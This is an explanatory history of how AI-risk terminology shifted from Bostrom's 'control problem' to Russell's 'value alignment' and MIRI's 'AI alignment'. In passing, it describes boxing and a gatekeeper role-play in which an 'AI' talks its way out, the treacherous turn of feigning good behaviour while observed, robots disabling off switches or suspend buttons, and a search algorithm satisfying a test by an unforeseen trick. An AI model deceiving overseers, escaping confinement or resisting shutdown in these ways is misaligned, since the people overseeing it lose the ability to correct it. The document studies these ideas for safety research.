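# How "the alignment problem" replaced "the control problem", 2015–2019

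## What "the control problem" meant in 2014

The alignment problem is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) that does what people intend, or that pursues goals people would endorse. Researchers still disagree about which wording is right. In 2014 a leading name for the problem was "the control problem", which Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*, a book published that year about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. By 2019 many people working on the problem said "value alignment" or "AI alignment" instead.

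The people who adopted "alignment" defined it in different ways, and some meant something narrower than Bostrom had meant by "control". Several have since explained why they changed terms, but mostly from memory years later. Documents from the time are better evidence, so this section starts with Bostrom's book.

A superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, is any mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is smart only at chess. The definition does not specify whether a superintelligence would be conscious or how it would be created. It could be a computer program, a software emulation of a human brain, or a person with heavy biological enhancement. Bostrom wrote that a breakthrough seemed "somewhat likely" at some point this century, but he did not claim that one was near.

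In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so its makers could not fix it after it misbehaved, as people normally do with machines. They would get one attempt, and they would need a method of control in place before the system became superintelligent.

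### Two principal-agent problems

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act in its interest but cannot be sure that the agent will do so. The usual example is an employer and an employee. Bostrom found two such problems in any project to build a superintelligence.

The first principal-agent problem, as Bostrom called it, is a conflict among people. A project's funders may worry that its scientists and programmers have their own plans. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory director worries that a Dr. T. R. Eason will sneak into the office at night and change the AI's goal from serving humanity to serving Dr. T. R. Eason. The remedies are familiar ones, such as background checks, version control for the code and independent auditors. They require no new science, but they cost money and slow the work down, so a project that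 believes it is in a race may skimp on them.

The second principal-agent problem is a conflict between the project and the machine. Even if everyone on the project is honest, the AI may act against the interests of the people who built it. In an example from later in the same chapter, the builders give the AI the goal of maximising pleasure. It might treat memory, perception and language as unnecessary, and fill the universe with minimal circuits that register pleasure and do nothing else. If its test for pleasure were slightly wrong, the circuits would feel nothing, and the result would be worthless even though the AI had pursued the goal it was given.

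Engineers usually catch faults of this kind by testing a product before they release it. Bostrom argued that they cannot rely on testing here, because a system capable of strategic planning can behave well while it is weak and under observation, then act on its real goals once it is strong. He called this the treacherous turn. He gave tests only a minor role, because good behaviour during development proves very little, although bad behaviour does prove that something is wrong.

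Bostrom was slightly inconsistent about what "the control problem" covers. On page 127 he asked how a project's sponsor could make sure that the finished superintelligence would realise the sponsor's goals, called that question the control problem, and divided it into the two parts just described. In an exhibit on the next page, he applied the name only to the conflict between the project and the machine. The summary at the start of the chapter uses the name in the same narrower sense, and the methods discussed in the rest of the chapter are all for dealing with the machine. The narrower reading is therefore better, though page 127 on its own supports the broader one.

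### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom sorted the remedies into two classes: capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. The capability control methods are boxing (confining the system and restricting its contact with the world), incentive methods (placing it where it benefits from cooperating), stunting (limiting its intellect or its access to information) and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown when they detect danger). The motivation selection methods are direct specification (writing out the goals or rules), domesticity (giving the system modest, narrow goals), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out what to value) and augmentation (starting from a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent). This vocabulary has lasted, and the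 EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an entry titled *Capability control method* that lists the same four capability control methods and contrasts them with motivation selection.

Bostrom described two kinds of boxing, physical and informational. A physical box denies the system robotic arms and other means of acting on its surroundings. He added a metal mesh to block radio waves, which a computer may be able to emit just by moving electrons around its circuits. An informational box cuts the system off from the internet and limits it to communicating with human gatekeepers through a text terminal, or perhaps to answering only yes or no.

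The human gatekeepers are the weak point of the box. Bostrom cited an informal experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which one person played the AI and had two hours of typed conversation to persuade another person to let it out. The "AI" escaped in three of five games. Five games are weak evidence, but the argument only requires that escape be possible. If a human can persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence can too. A project could prevent this by sealing the box completely, but the AI would then be useless.

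The two classes can be hard to tell apart. Bostrom filed the threat of punishment under capability control, for example, even though an AI that obeys the law because it fears punishment seems to be controlled through its motives. His test was whether a method changes the AI's final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. Punishment leaves those goals unchanged and rules out the outcomes in which the AI cheats and gets away with it.

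One of Bostrom's incentive schemes combined capability control with motivation selection, because the designers would have to make the AI want the reward. They would give it the final goal of collecting secret number sequences, which the project would hand over one at a time for as long as the AI cooperated. The first sequence would supply 99% of all the satisfaction, or utility, that the AI could ever get, the next would supply 99% of what remained, and so on. Everything beyond the next sequence would then be worth very little by comparison. An AI that saw at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence if it rebelled, and less than a 1% risk if it cooperated, would always cooperate. Bostrom noted that the AI might still not trust its operators to hand over the sequences.

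Bostrom clearly considered motivation selection more important than capability control. At the start of chapter 12, he called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" and wrote that people would have to master motivation selection unless they meant to keep a superintelligence confined forever. The book's section on capability control methods runs to about nine pages, while chapters 12 and 13, on how to give a machine values and how to choose them, take up 43. Chapter 12 opens with what Bostrom called the value-loading problem. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness, for example, has to define happiness in terms that ultimately reduce to mathematical operators and memory addresses, and has to do so before the AI is clever enough to resist correction.

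Bostrom's control problem included shaping a machine's goals as well as containing it, although the word "control" may suggest only containment. Anyone trying in 2014 to work out how a very capable machine could acquire good values was working on the control problem by his definition, and specifically on the part he thought decisive.

The term was also narrow in that Bostrom defined it only for superintelligence. A trading program that loses its owner's money may do serious harm, but it poses no control problem in his sense, since the owner can test it, switch it off and repair it. Researchers could work on the control problem in advance, and Bostrom thought some of the next generation's best mathematicians should, but they had no superintelligence to study. A researcher who wanted a name for the misbehaviour of learning systems already in use would have had to stretch Bostrom's term or find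 another.

### Friendly AI, the older name

The term "Friendly AI" preceded "the control problem". From 2001 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that began as the Singularity Institute, used it both for AI that reliably benefits people and for the study of how to build such AI. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in June 2001, defined the study as concerned with "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

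That definition differs from Bostrom's in two ways. Its threshold is lower, since a system could make real-world plans without exceeding human beings at nearly everything. It also requires the system's actions to benefit humans, whereas Bostrom spoke of the interests of the project. Both definitions concern what the machine does, so they allow any method that works, although the subtitle of Yudkowsky's work, *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*, points to goals as the means. Bostrom continued to use the adjective "friendly". He warned of "unfriendly superintelligence" in his preface, and wrote in chapter 12 that an agent must be "fundamentally friendly" by the time it can reflect on its own agency.

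### The people and organisations

Several of the people who figure in the change of name knew Bostrom's thinking before the book appeared. His acknowledgements thank Stuart Russell, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two founders of DeepMind, among many others, for discussions. The main figures are these:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014.
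- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of a standard textbook on AI.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was its leading early theorist.
- Nate Soares joined MIRI as a researcher and became its executive director in 2015.
- Rob Bensinger worked on MIRI's communications, and later wrote down part of its history.
- Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked at OpenAI, wrote about "AI control" until 2017.
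- MIRI studied the mathematics and philosophy of making smarter-than-human AI safe.
- OpenAI is an AI company in San Francisco that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory.
- DeepMind is an AI laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014.

### The term in use

Readers quickly picked up Bostrom's phrase and used it more loosely. In August 2014 the legal philosopher John Danaher was writing a series of blog posts about the book. Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) presents the control problem as one facing engineers, who will want their AI to behave in a way that is consistent with human flourishing, and perhaps supports it. A piece by Danaher published that month on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site describes motivation selection as getting the AI to pursue goals in the human interest.

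Both wordings change what counts as solving the problem. Bostrom's sponsor could be anyone from a single person to all of humanity. Building a superintelligence that faithfully served a selfish sponsor would therefore solve the second principal-agent problem, but not the control problem as Danaher worded it.

MIRI itself helped to spread the phrase by backing a weekly online reading group on the book. A post titled *Superintelligence reading group* announced the group on the discussion site LessWrong. The group reached Bostrom's chapter on control in the week of 8 December 2014. Its post for that week, *Superintelligence 13*, divides "this 'control problem'" into the two principal-agent problems, following page 127 rather than the exhibit. It describes the second as the problem of "a developer wanting their AI to fulfill their wishes". This description omits the word "superintelligence" and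 would fit any AI. The summariser was probably using shorthand, not deliberately redefining the problem.

The same post quotes two sceptics. Brian Clegg, in a mostly favourable review, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The writer Kevin Kelly expected that engineers would simply reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Bostrom had already answered both in his preface, where he wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not let people do either.

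The comments used both the older name, Friendly AI, and the newer one, the control problem. One participant wrote of "FAI development at MIRI", where FAI stands for Friendly AI. Another question was whether the control problem had any solutions other than capability control and motivation selection. In reply, a commenter argued that these two classes cover nearly all the possibilities for an agent. An agent does something because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it, so changing its behaviour requires changing either the goal or the reasoning. The remaining option, according to a follow-up comment, was to leave the agent alone and change the world around it so that a different action serves the same goal.

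## Stuart Russell and "the value alignment problem"

Stuart Russell worried about much the same danger as Bostrom, but in late 2014 he called it "the value alignment problem". He applied the name to household robots as well as to superintelligence, and he and colleagues at Berkeley later defined the problem mathematically. His 2019 book on the subject still has "control" in its subtitle.

The name appears in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 14 November 2014), a reply to a discussion of "the myth of AI" on Edge, a website that publishes short pieces by scientists. Russell wrote that AI researchers build machines whose decisions score highly on a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. People write this function, and it may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are very hard to pin down. He added that a capable enough system will protect its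 own existence and gather resources, since both help with almost any task.

Russell gave a mathematical reason why small omissions matter. Suppose a system optimises over *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective penalises this. A car programmed only to minimise journey time, for example, may accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers sick. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the system's solution may be terrible for them.

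Russell wanted AI to become "provably aligned with human values", and he wanted researchers to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems that operate in the human environment". His problem was wider than Bostrom's control problem, which was defined only for superintelligence. It was also narrower, because it concerned only the machine's objective. For example, a superintelligence with bad goals in a perfectly sealed box would be under control for the time being but still misaligned.

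### "Control" as a separate heading

Two months later, Russell helped to write a document in which "control" and "aligning" are names for different jobs. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, drafted a list of research topics, and many other researchers commented on it. The version of 23 January 2015 divides the technical work on making AI robust into four areas:

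- Verification is proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted.
- Validity is making sure that a system with those properties does not behave badly anyway.
- Security is preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control is keeping "meaningful human control" over a system once it is running.

The document summarizes the last of these as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" In the short term, this meant problems such as how a self-driving car returns control to its driver. In the long term, it meant building "corrigible" systems, which do not resist attempts to switch them off or change them.

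The document uses the word "aligning", in quotation marks, under validity, where it discusses how hard it would be to match the values of powerful AI systems to "our own values and preferences". It puts boxing, which Bostrom had classed as capability control, under security, and calls the boxes "containers". Bostrom's control problem was therefore spread over several headings, one of which was now called "control". Anyone using the words this way could not have replaced "control" with "alignment", because a research programme needed both.

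Russell was already using "value alignment" on its own elsewhere. In his answer to Edge's 2015 question to its contributors, he wrote that a machine may make "ineffably stupid" decisions if its utility function is "not well aligned with human values", however well it maximises that function. He thought companies would have good economic reasons to work on this, since domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share much of the human value system.

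### Alignment as a game

Russell preferred inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward that person is pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, argued that IRL alone would not solve the value alignment problem. To be helpful and safe, the paper said, an autonomous system "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment".

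"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function as its own would want coffee in the morning, when it should want its owner to have coffee. This is easy to fix. The harder flaw is that IRL assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as if no robot were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently does not teach the robot very well. It would be better to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, although neither makes the coffee any sooner.

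Their remedy, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot. Its parts are:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- *T*, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. The true one, θ, describes what the human wants, and only the human sees it.
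- *R*, the reward function, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. Both players receive the same reward.
- *P*₀, the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of θ, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and collect the reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so the designer does not have to add either as a separate goal.

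In the paper's example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. An "expert" demonstrator, meaning one who takes the best immediate reward, makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and acts on the average of that range, 0.25. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. To her, they are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, which brings the total for the game to 46.92 with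 the 1.02 from the first two staples.

She does better by making one paperclip and one staple. She gets 0.02 less on her own turn, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, bringing the total to 51.

By the same arithmetic, she should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). The mixed demonstration always brings a total of 51, while the expert one brings 92(1 − θ) when θ is below 0.5, which is less than 51 if θ is above 41/92. The upper limit follows by symmetry. An expert would choose the mixed demonstration only when θ is exactly 0.5. The average total over all values of θ rises only slightly in this example, from 69 to about 69.3, because most values are far enough from 0.5 for the expert demonstration to work well.

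Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to show that in some games, the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to give it something other than an expert demonstration. An engineer who builds a robot on that assumption should therefore expect experienced users to violate it for good reasons.

They also tested teaching in a simulation. The human steered a robot around a grid in which some squares were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. The expert went directly to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward settings, robots that watched the teacher lost less reward through wrong guesses about what the human wanted. But an algorithm played the human, so the experiment measured what a near-ideal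 teacher could achieve, and people may teach quite differently.

The results also depended on how rational the robot assumed the human to be. It did best with an assumption somewhere between random and perfect behaviour. When it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing by watching, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, too many different rewards fitted the same path.

CIRL was easier to solve than most games in which players hold private information. The human's only private information is θ, so the robot can play optimally by tracking the current state and its beliefs about θ, without remembering the full history. But the proof assumes that someone could program both players to follow a joint plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported solutions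 to larger games, including a cooking task in which CIRL did better than ordinary IRL. It still described value alignment in the real world as far off.

CIRL also leaves out part of what worried Bostrom. Like him, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared value alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, but they wrote that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". Unlike an employee, who has desires of her own, the robot in CIRL has the sole goal of maximising the human's reward, which it does not yet know. Bostrom's treacherous turn involves a machine that has acquired some other goal and hides it. CIRL does not cover such a machine, and it offers no method for ensuring that a real learning system starts with the robot's goal.

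### Objections to the phrase

"Value alignment" can suggest that machines have values of their own, which people must bring into line with human ones. Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised this objection years later, noting that in ordinary speech values belong to people. The opening sentence of the CIRL paper encourages this reading by describing a system aligning "its values" with those of humans, but the coffee example in the introduction corrects it.

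In his 2015 answer to Edge, Russell wrote that a robot watching its owner make breakfast "is not learning to desire coffee or tea". He made the same point in October 2019 on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, where he said that the goal was not to build machines with values identical to human ones, and that the misunderstanding perhaps came "from the phrase value alignment". He also thought nobody could install the right objective in a machine, because people do not fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, which some people love and others find disgusting, so he did not know whether he wanted any.

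Other critics asked whose values the machine should serve. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that people in AI usually answered "the user's values" when pressed, although Russell had written of the values of the human race. It objects that they were using "value" for what a political scientist or economist would call a preference. A user may prefer something that is bad for everyone else, so serving the user and serving the human race can require opposite behaviour from a machine.

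By then the phrase had spread well beyond Berkeley. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks to human survival, drew up 23 principles for AI at a conference in Asilomar, California. Under the tenth, "Value Alignment", designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure that the systems' "goals and behaviors" match human values for as long as they run (text reproduced in a California legislative resolution on LegiScan). This is broader than Russell's usage, because it covers behaviour as well as goals. *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019) lists "Human Control" as a separate principle, so the conference followed the 2015 priorities in treating alignment and control as different things. In February the Future of Life Institute (2017) invited readers to discuss how people could agree on human values, and how an AI could be aligned with one person and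 with everyone else at the same time.

Russell answered the question of whose values in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. *Human-Compatible AI*, a later article by Gardels in the magazine *Noema*, quotes the passage at length. Russell blamed a clash between two meanings of "value". In ordinary usage, values help people resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He meant the technical sense and recommended saying "human preferences" instead. He said a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary, while keeping track of the uncertainty in its predictions. He did not want to install one set of values in every machine.

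This answers the charge that Russell wanted to impose his own morality, but does not settle what a machine should do when people's preferences conflict. In his reply to Gardels, Russell suggested that a simple utilitarian AI could add up everyone's utilities, and said that any decision-maker, human or machine, would have to make trade-offs. But adding up utilities is a disputed moral view. Russell also told Gardels that one person's right to life should "every time" override another's religious belief that required killing them, and a simple sum does not guarantee that. CIRL does not address conflicts between people, because it has only one human. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell called the case of one machine and one human relatively straightforward, and said that "all kinds of complications" arise with more people.

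The ambiguity persists in *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course in which Hu (2026) defines the problem as designing AI agents that will do "what we really want them to do". That could mean what people intend, what they prefer or what is in their best interest, and Hu then asks about people other than the user.

### The subtitle of *Human Compatible*

The full title of Russell's book is *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. By 2019 he had spent about five years writing about value alignment, so the subtitle looks like a step back towards Bostrom's term.

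Russell had been using several names. In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) called for "provably beneficial systems" and used "value alignment" as the heading for one part of the work. He summed up his approach in three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, the robot is at first uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best evidence about them.

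In slides for a MIRI event, Russell explained how this uncertainty could keep people in control. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off, but a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. If it lets the owner decide, and she stops the plan only if it is bad, the average rises to 7.

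The argument holds only if the owner judges well enough, and it weakens as the robot becomes more confident. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting for her, and it loses if she might stop the plan by mistake.

On this account, people need to keep control of machines, and they can do so by making the machines uncertain about human preferences. That would explain why Russell wrote about value alignment for years and then chose "the Problem of Control" as a subtitle. His remarks in 2019 fit this reading. In a July interview with the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* series, he said that if AI succeeds, people will need to "know how to control these systems". On the Future of Life Institute podcast in October, he described the difficulty of building something more powerful than human beings: "somehow you've got to make sure that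 it never actually has any power". He also recalled that the first edition of his textbook, in the mid-1990s, had raised the possibility that "we could lose control".

These remarks are about the danger, though, not the choice of words. Russell may also have thought that "control" would mean more to general readers, whom he named on the podcast as one of the book's audiences. Either way, he used both terms and did not treat "alignment" as a replacement for "control". The word he explicitly advised people to avoid was "values".

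### Who coined the term

Russell did not invent the phrase "value alignment". Shapiro and Shachter used it twelve years before his Edge essay, in *User-agent value alignment* (2002), which appeared in a technical report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their subject was also a principal-agent problem, with a user as the principal and "a technological artifact" with different values as the agent. They claimed to prove that the conditions for trust between the two can always be created.

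There is little sign that Russell took the phrase from Shapiro and Shachter. The CIRL paper has a passage on principal-agent models, but none of its 26 references is to their work. He may have seen their report and forgotten it, or he may have put two common words together independently.

Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone there had used it publicly as the name of the problem. According to a longer version of his account, Russell and MIRI both disliked "the control problem" and were looking for a new name. Bensinger wrote this years later, partly from a conversation with Yudkowsky, and warned readers to take the longer version with a grain of salt. Nate Soares had skimmed it and said it did not quite match his own memory. The subtitle of *Human Compatible*, "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control", is also some evidence against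 the claim that Russell disliked Bostrom's term, although he may have changed his mind by 2019.

Bensinger also checked MIRI's drafts, which are better evidence. They used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay came out between those dates, so the timing is consistent with either a private suggestion from Russell or MIRI simply having read the essay. MIRI soon seems to have influenced Russell too, since the research priorities document of January 2015 cites two MIRI papers for the difficulty of "aligning" values.

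Another person later reported asking Russell at an event whether he had coined the name, and said Russell denied it. The report is second-hand and does not quote him. It does not contradict Bensinger, because Russell could have recommended a term he had not invented. Most likely, the phrase was already in print, Russell made it prominent in the debate about advanced AI, and MIRI took "alignment" from him and dropped "value".

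## MIRI's change from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" as the name for its goal between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to drafts that Rob Bensinger later checked. Bensinger added that MIRI's writers had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". Another participant in the same online discussion recalled earlier MIRI papers that mentioned in passing AI aligned with human values.

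MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described any "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals" as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned".

Like Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendly AI, this definition requires a benefit to people. But it refers to the system's goals, while his refers to its actions, and it covers only systems smarter than humans. It also requires reliability, so a machine that pursues a good goal erratically is not aligned.

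### What the 2014 agenda covered

Soares and Fallenstein named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct it. The third is necessary because the first version of the agent will contain mistakes.

Most of the agenda, about six pages, concerns reliability, and about one page concerns how a machine could learn what to value. As an example of unreliable design, Soares and Fallenstein described an experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm passed the test in a way nobody had foreseen, by turning tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up the signal of nearby computers.

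Another example has even less to do with human values. Suppose the goal is to fill the world with as much diamond as possible, and the programmers define diamond exactly, as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The machine still has to find atoms in its own model of the world. If that model is based on quantum physics, it may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to an atom, and then the definition is no help in finding one. Soares and Fallenstein called this the ontology identification problem.

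Their use of "aligned" was not fully consistent. They defined an aligned system as one that is reliable and has good goals, but later on the same page they wrote that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only "if they are aligned with human interests". This second sense, in which a reliable system may still not be aligned, is close to Russell's idea of value alignment.

The revised and retitled agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, removes this inconsistency. Soares and Fallenstein kept the definition but changed the later sentence to require that the agent "actually pursues desirable outcomes". They also added a footnote saying that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests", since they did not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

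MIRI's post *New paper* (27 July 2016) announced the agenda's new title. MIRI wanted the title to show how the agenda differed from a second one it was publishing that day. One later commenter dated the rewrite to 2017, the year after the new title was announced.

### The interests of the operators

The second agenda was about machine learning, in which a system learns from data or rewards instead of following rules written by a programmer. MIRI (2016) had announced it on 4 May as "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems", and half of the research team was to work on it. By July, MIRI had dropped "value" from the title. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to design learning systems whose behaviour is "aligned with the interests of the operators".

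Operators mattered because the new agenda was mainly about what MIRI called task AI, which carries out limited jobs it is given. Bostrom's contrasting term was a "sovereign", an AI that pursues large, long-term goals on its own. The designers of a sovereign have to decide what would be good for the world, while those of a task AI mainly have to make sure that it does the job its operator has in mind without doing damage.

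Taylor and colleagues used the example of a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The operators would probably approve of a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. They would not approve of a plan to cover the land with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere, even if it found the cure sooner. The agenda lists eight research topics that bear on the difference:

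- Inductive ambiguity identification: the system notices when its training data do not settle a case. If every photograph of a tank shows a cloudy day, it should ask about a tank in sunshine.
- Robust human imitation: the system copies how a person does a difficult task.
- Informed oversight: the system helps a human judge its work, for example by revealing that it plagiarised a story.
- Generalizable environmental goals: asked to put a strawberry in the room, the system does so, and does not merely trick its own sensors into detecting one.
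- Conservative concepts: the system avoids strange cases that technically fit a description, such as a minuscule burrito.
- Impact measures: the system builds a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials.
- Mild optimization: the system stops when it has done the job well enough.
- Averting instrumental incentives: the system has no reason to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist a shutdown.

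These topics require a machine to know something about what people want, although none of them addresses which values are right. In MIRI's example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and has to work out whether the cat counts as food. A robot that identifies ambiguities would ask, while one with conservative concepts would assume that cats are not food.

Bensinger later wrote that by July 2016 "aligned" had become shorthand for being aligned with the operators' interests. The agenda supports him, but its wording varies. MIRI had shifted its focus to the operators but still cared about everyone else. Taylor and colleagues quoted Russell on the values of the human race and wanted machines to follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large". MIRI's post about the paper described the shared problem as aligning AI with "human interests", as it had in 2014.

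In April 2017 the Future of Life Institute republished a talk that Soares had given at Google, which was still about aligning smarter-than-human AI "with operators' goals".

MIRI also began to apply the new word to its earlier work. In an August 2016 strategy update, it wrote that its primary goal since 2013 had been "technical progress on AI alignment" (MIRI 2016), though in 2013 it would have called this work Friendly AI research. MIRI's later descriptions of itself therefore make the change look at least a year earlier than it was.

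### Arbital's definition by outcomes

Yudkowsky (2015) gave the broadest definition in *AI alignment*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He defined the subject as the study of how to build highly capable AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He compared this to pointing a rocket in the right direction after building it.

Yudkowsky called both "good" and "advanced agent" placeholders for ideas still under debate. His subject was broad enough to include the dispute over how quickly an AI might become more capable once it passes certain thresholds. It also included Russell's "value alignment problem" of matching an AI's preferences to human ones, which Yudkowsky described as the main subproblem.

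People at MIRI were probably using the broad and narrow meanings side by side, depending on what they were writing about. The dates do not support a sequence of three stages, from beneficial goals in 2014 to the operators' interests in July 2016 and then to this page's definition. Yudkowsky created the page on 26 March 2015 and last updated it on 27 January 2017. An earlier version already defined the subject by "good real-world outcomes", though it called the subject "Value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory". Soares's Google talk, which refers to operators, appeared after the final update.

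The outcome definition is also the closest to "Friendly AI" as Yudkowsky defined it in 2001. Both set a standard for what happens when a machine runs, without specifying how to meet it. By this definition, "AI alignment" was largely a new name for the subject MIRI was already studying.

Yudkowsky also considered the name "AI safety" but thought it made the work sound like an optional extra. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what a bridge is for. He likewise wanted good outcomes to be part of the ordinary problem of building an advanced AI.

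### Yudkowsky's Stanford talk

On 5 May 2016, the day after MIRI announced its machine learning agenda, Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford University called *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He contrasted Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans with the much smaller problem of getting a very powerful agent to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". The notes for the talk still cited the forthcoming agenda as "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", so MIRI was using both "AI alignment" and "value alignment" that week.

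The main example in the abridged transcript published as MIRI's *AI Alignment* is a robot that has to fill a cauldron. The robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This goes wrong in two ways. The utility function leaves out other things people care about, such as whether the workshop floods and whether anyone dies. The robot also can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so it always has a slight reason to pour in more water. Yudkowsky said that people who ask how to fix this mismatch in a way that will not break again later are doing "AI alignment theory".

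One possible fix is to penalise side effects. The robot's utility becomes 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty, but someone has to define impact. If impact is the number of things an action disturbs, the penalty stops working once the robot learns about gravity. Moving any particle has a slight effect on every other particle its gravity can reach, so all actions incur the same penalty.

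Yudkowsky next tried measuring how far each part of the world ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This gives a robot that cures cancer a reason to make sure its patients die anyway, since that keeps the death statistics unchanged.

He then turned to the suspend button. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself safely once someone presses the button. If the robot expects 0.95 from filling the cauldron and 0.99 from suspending itself, it will try to get someone to press the button. If the numbers are reversed, it will try to stop people from pressing it.

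The obvious remedy is to add a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

θ = (best expected score from the normal task) − (best expected score from suspension)

In this case θ is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, which makes the two scores equal. But the robot's actions can also change θ. If it disconnects the button, its best score from suspension falls and θ rises to compensate, so it loses nothing. It therefore acts as if it had only the normal task and nobody would ever press the button. Yudkowsky said the problem was still open.

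Everyone wants a full cauldron and a dry floor, so there is no moral disagreement here. The difficulty is getting a machine to produce that result.

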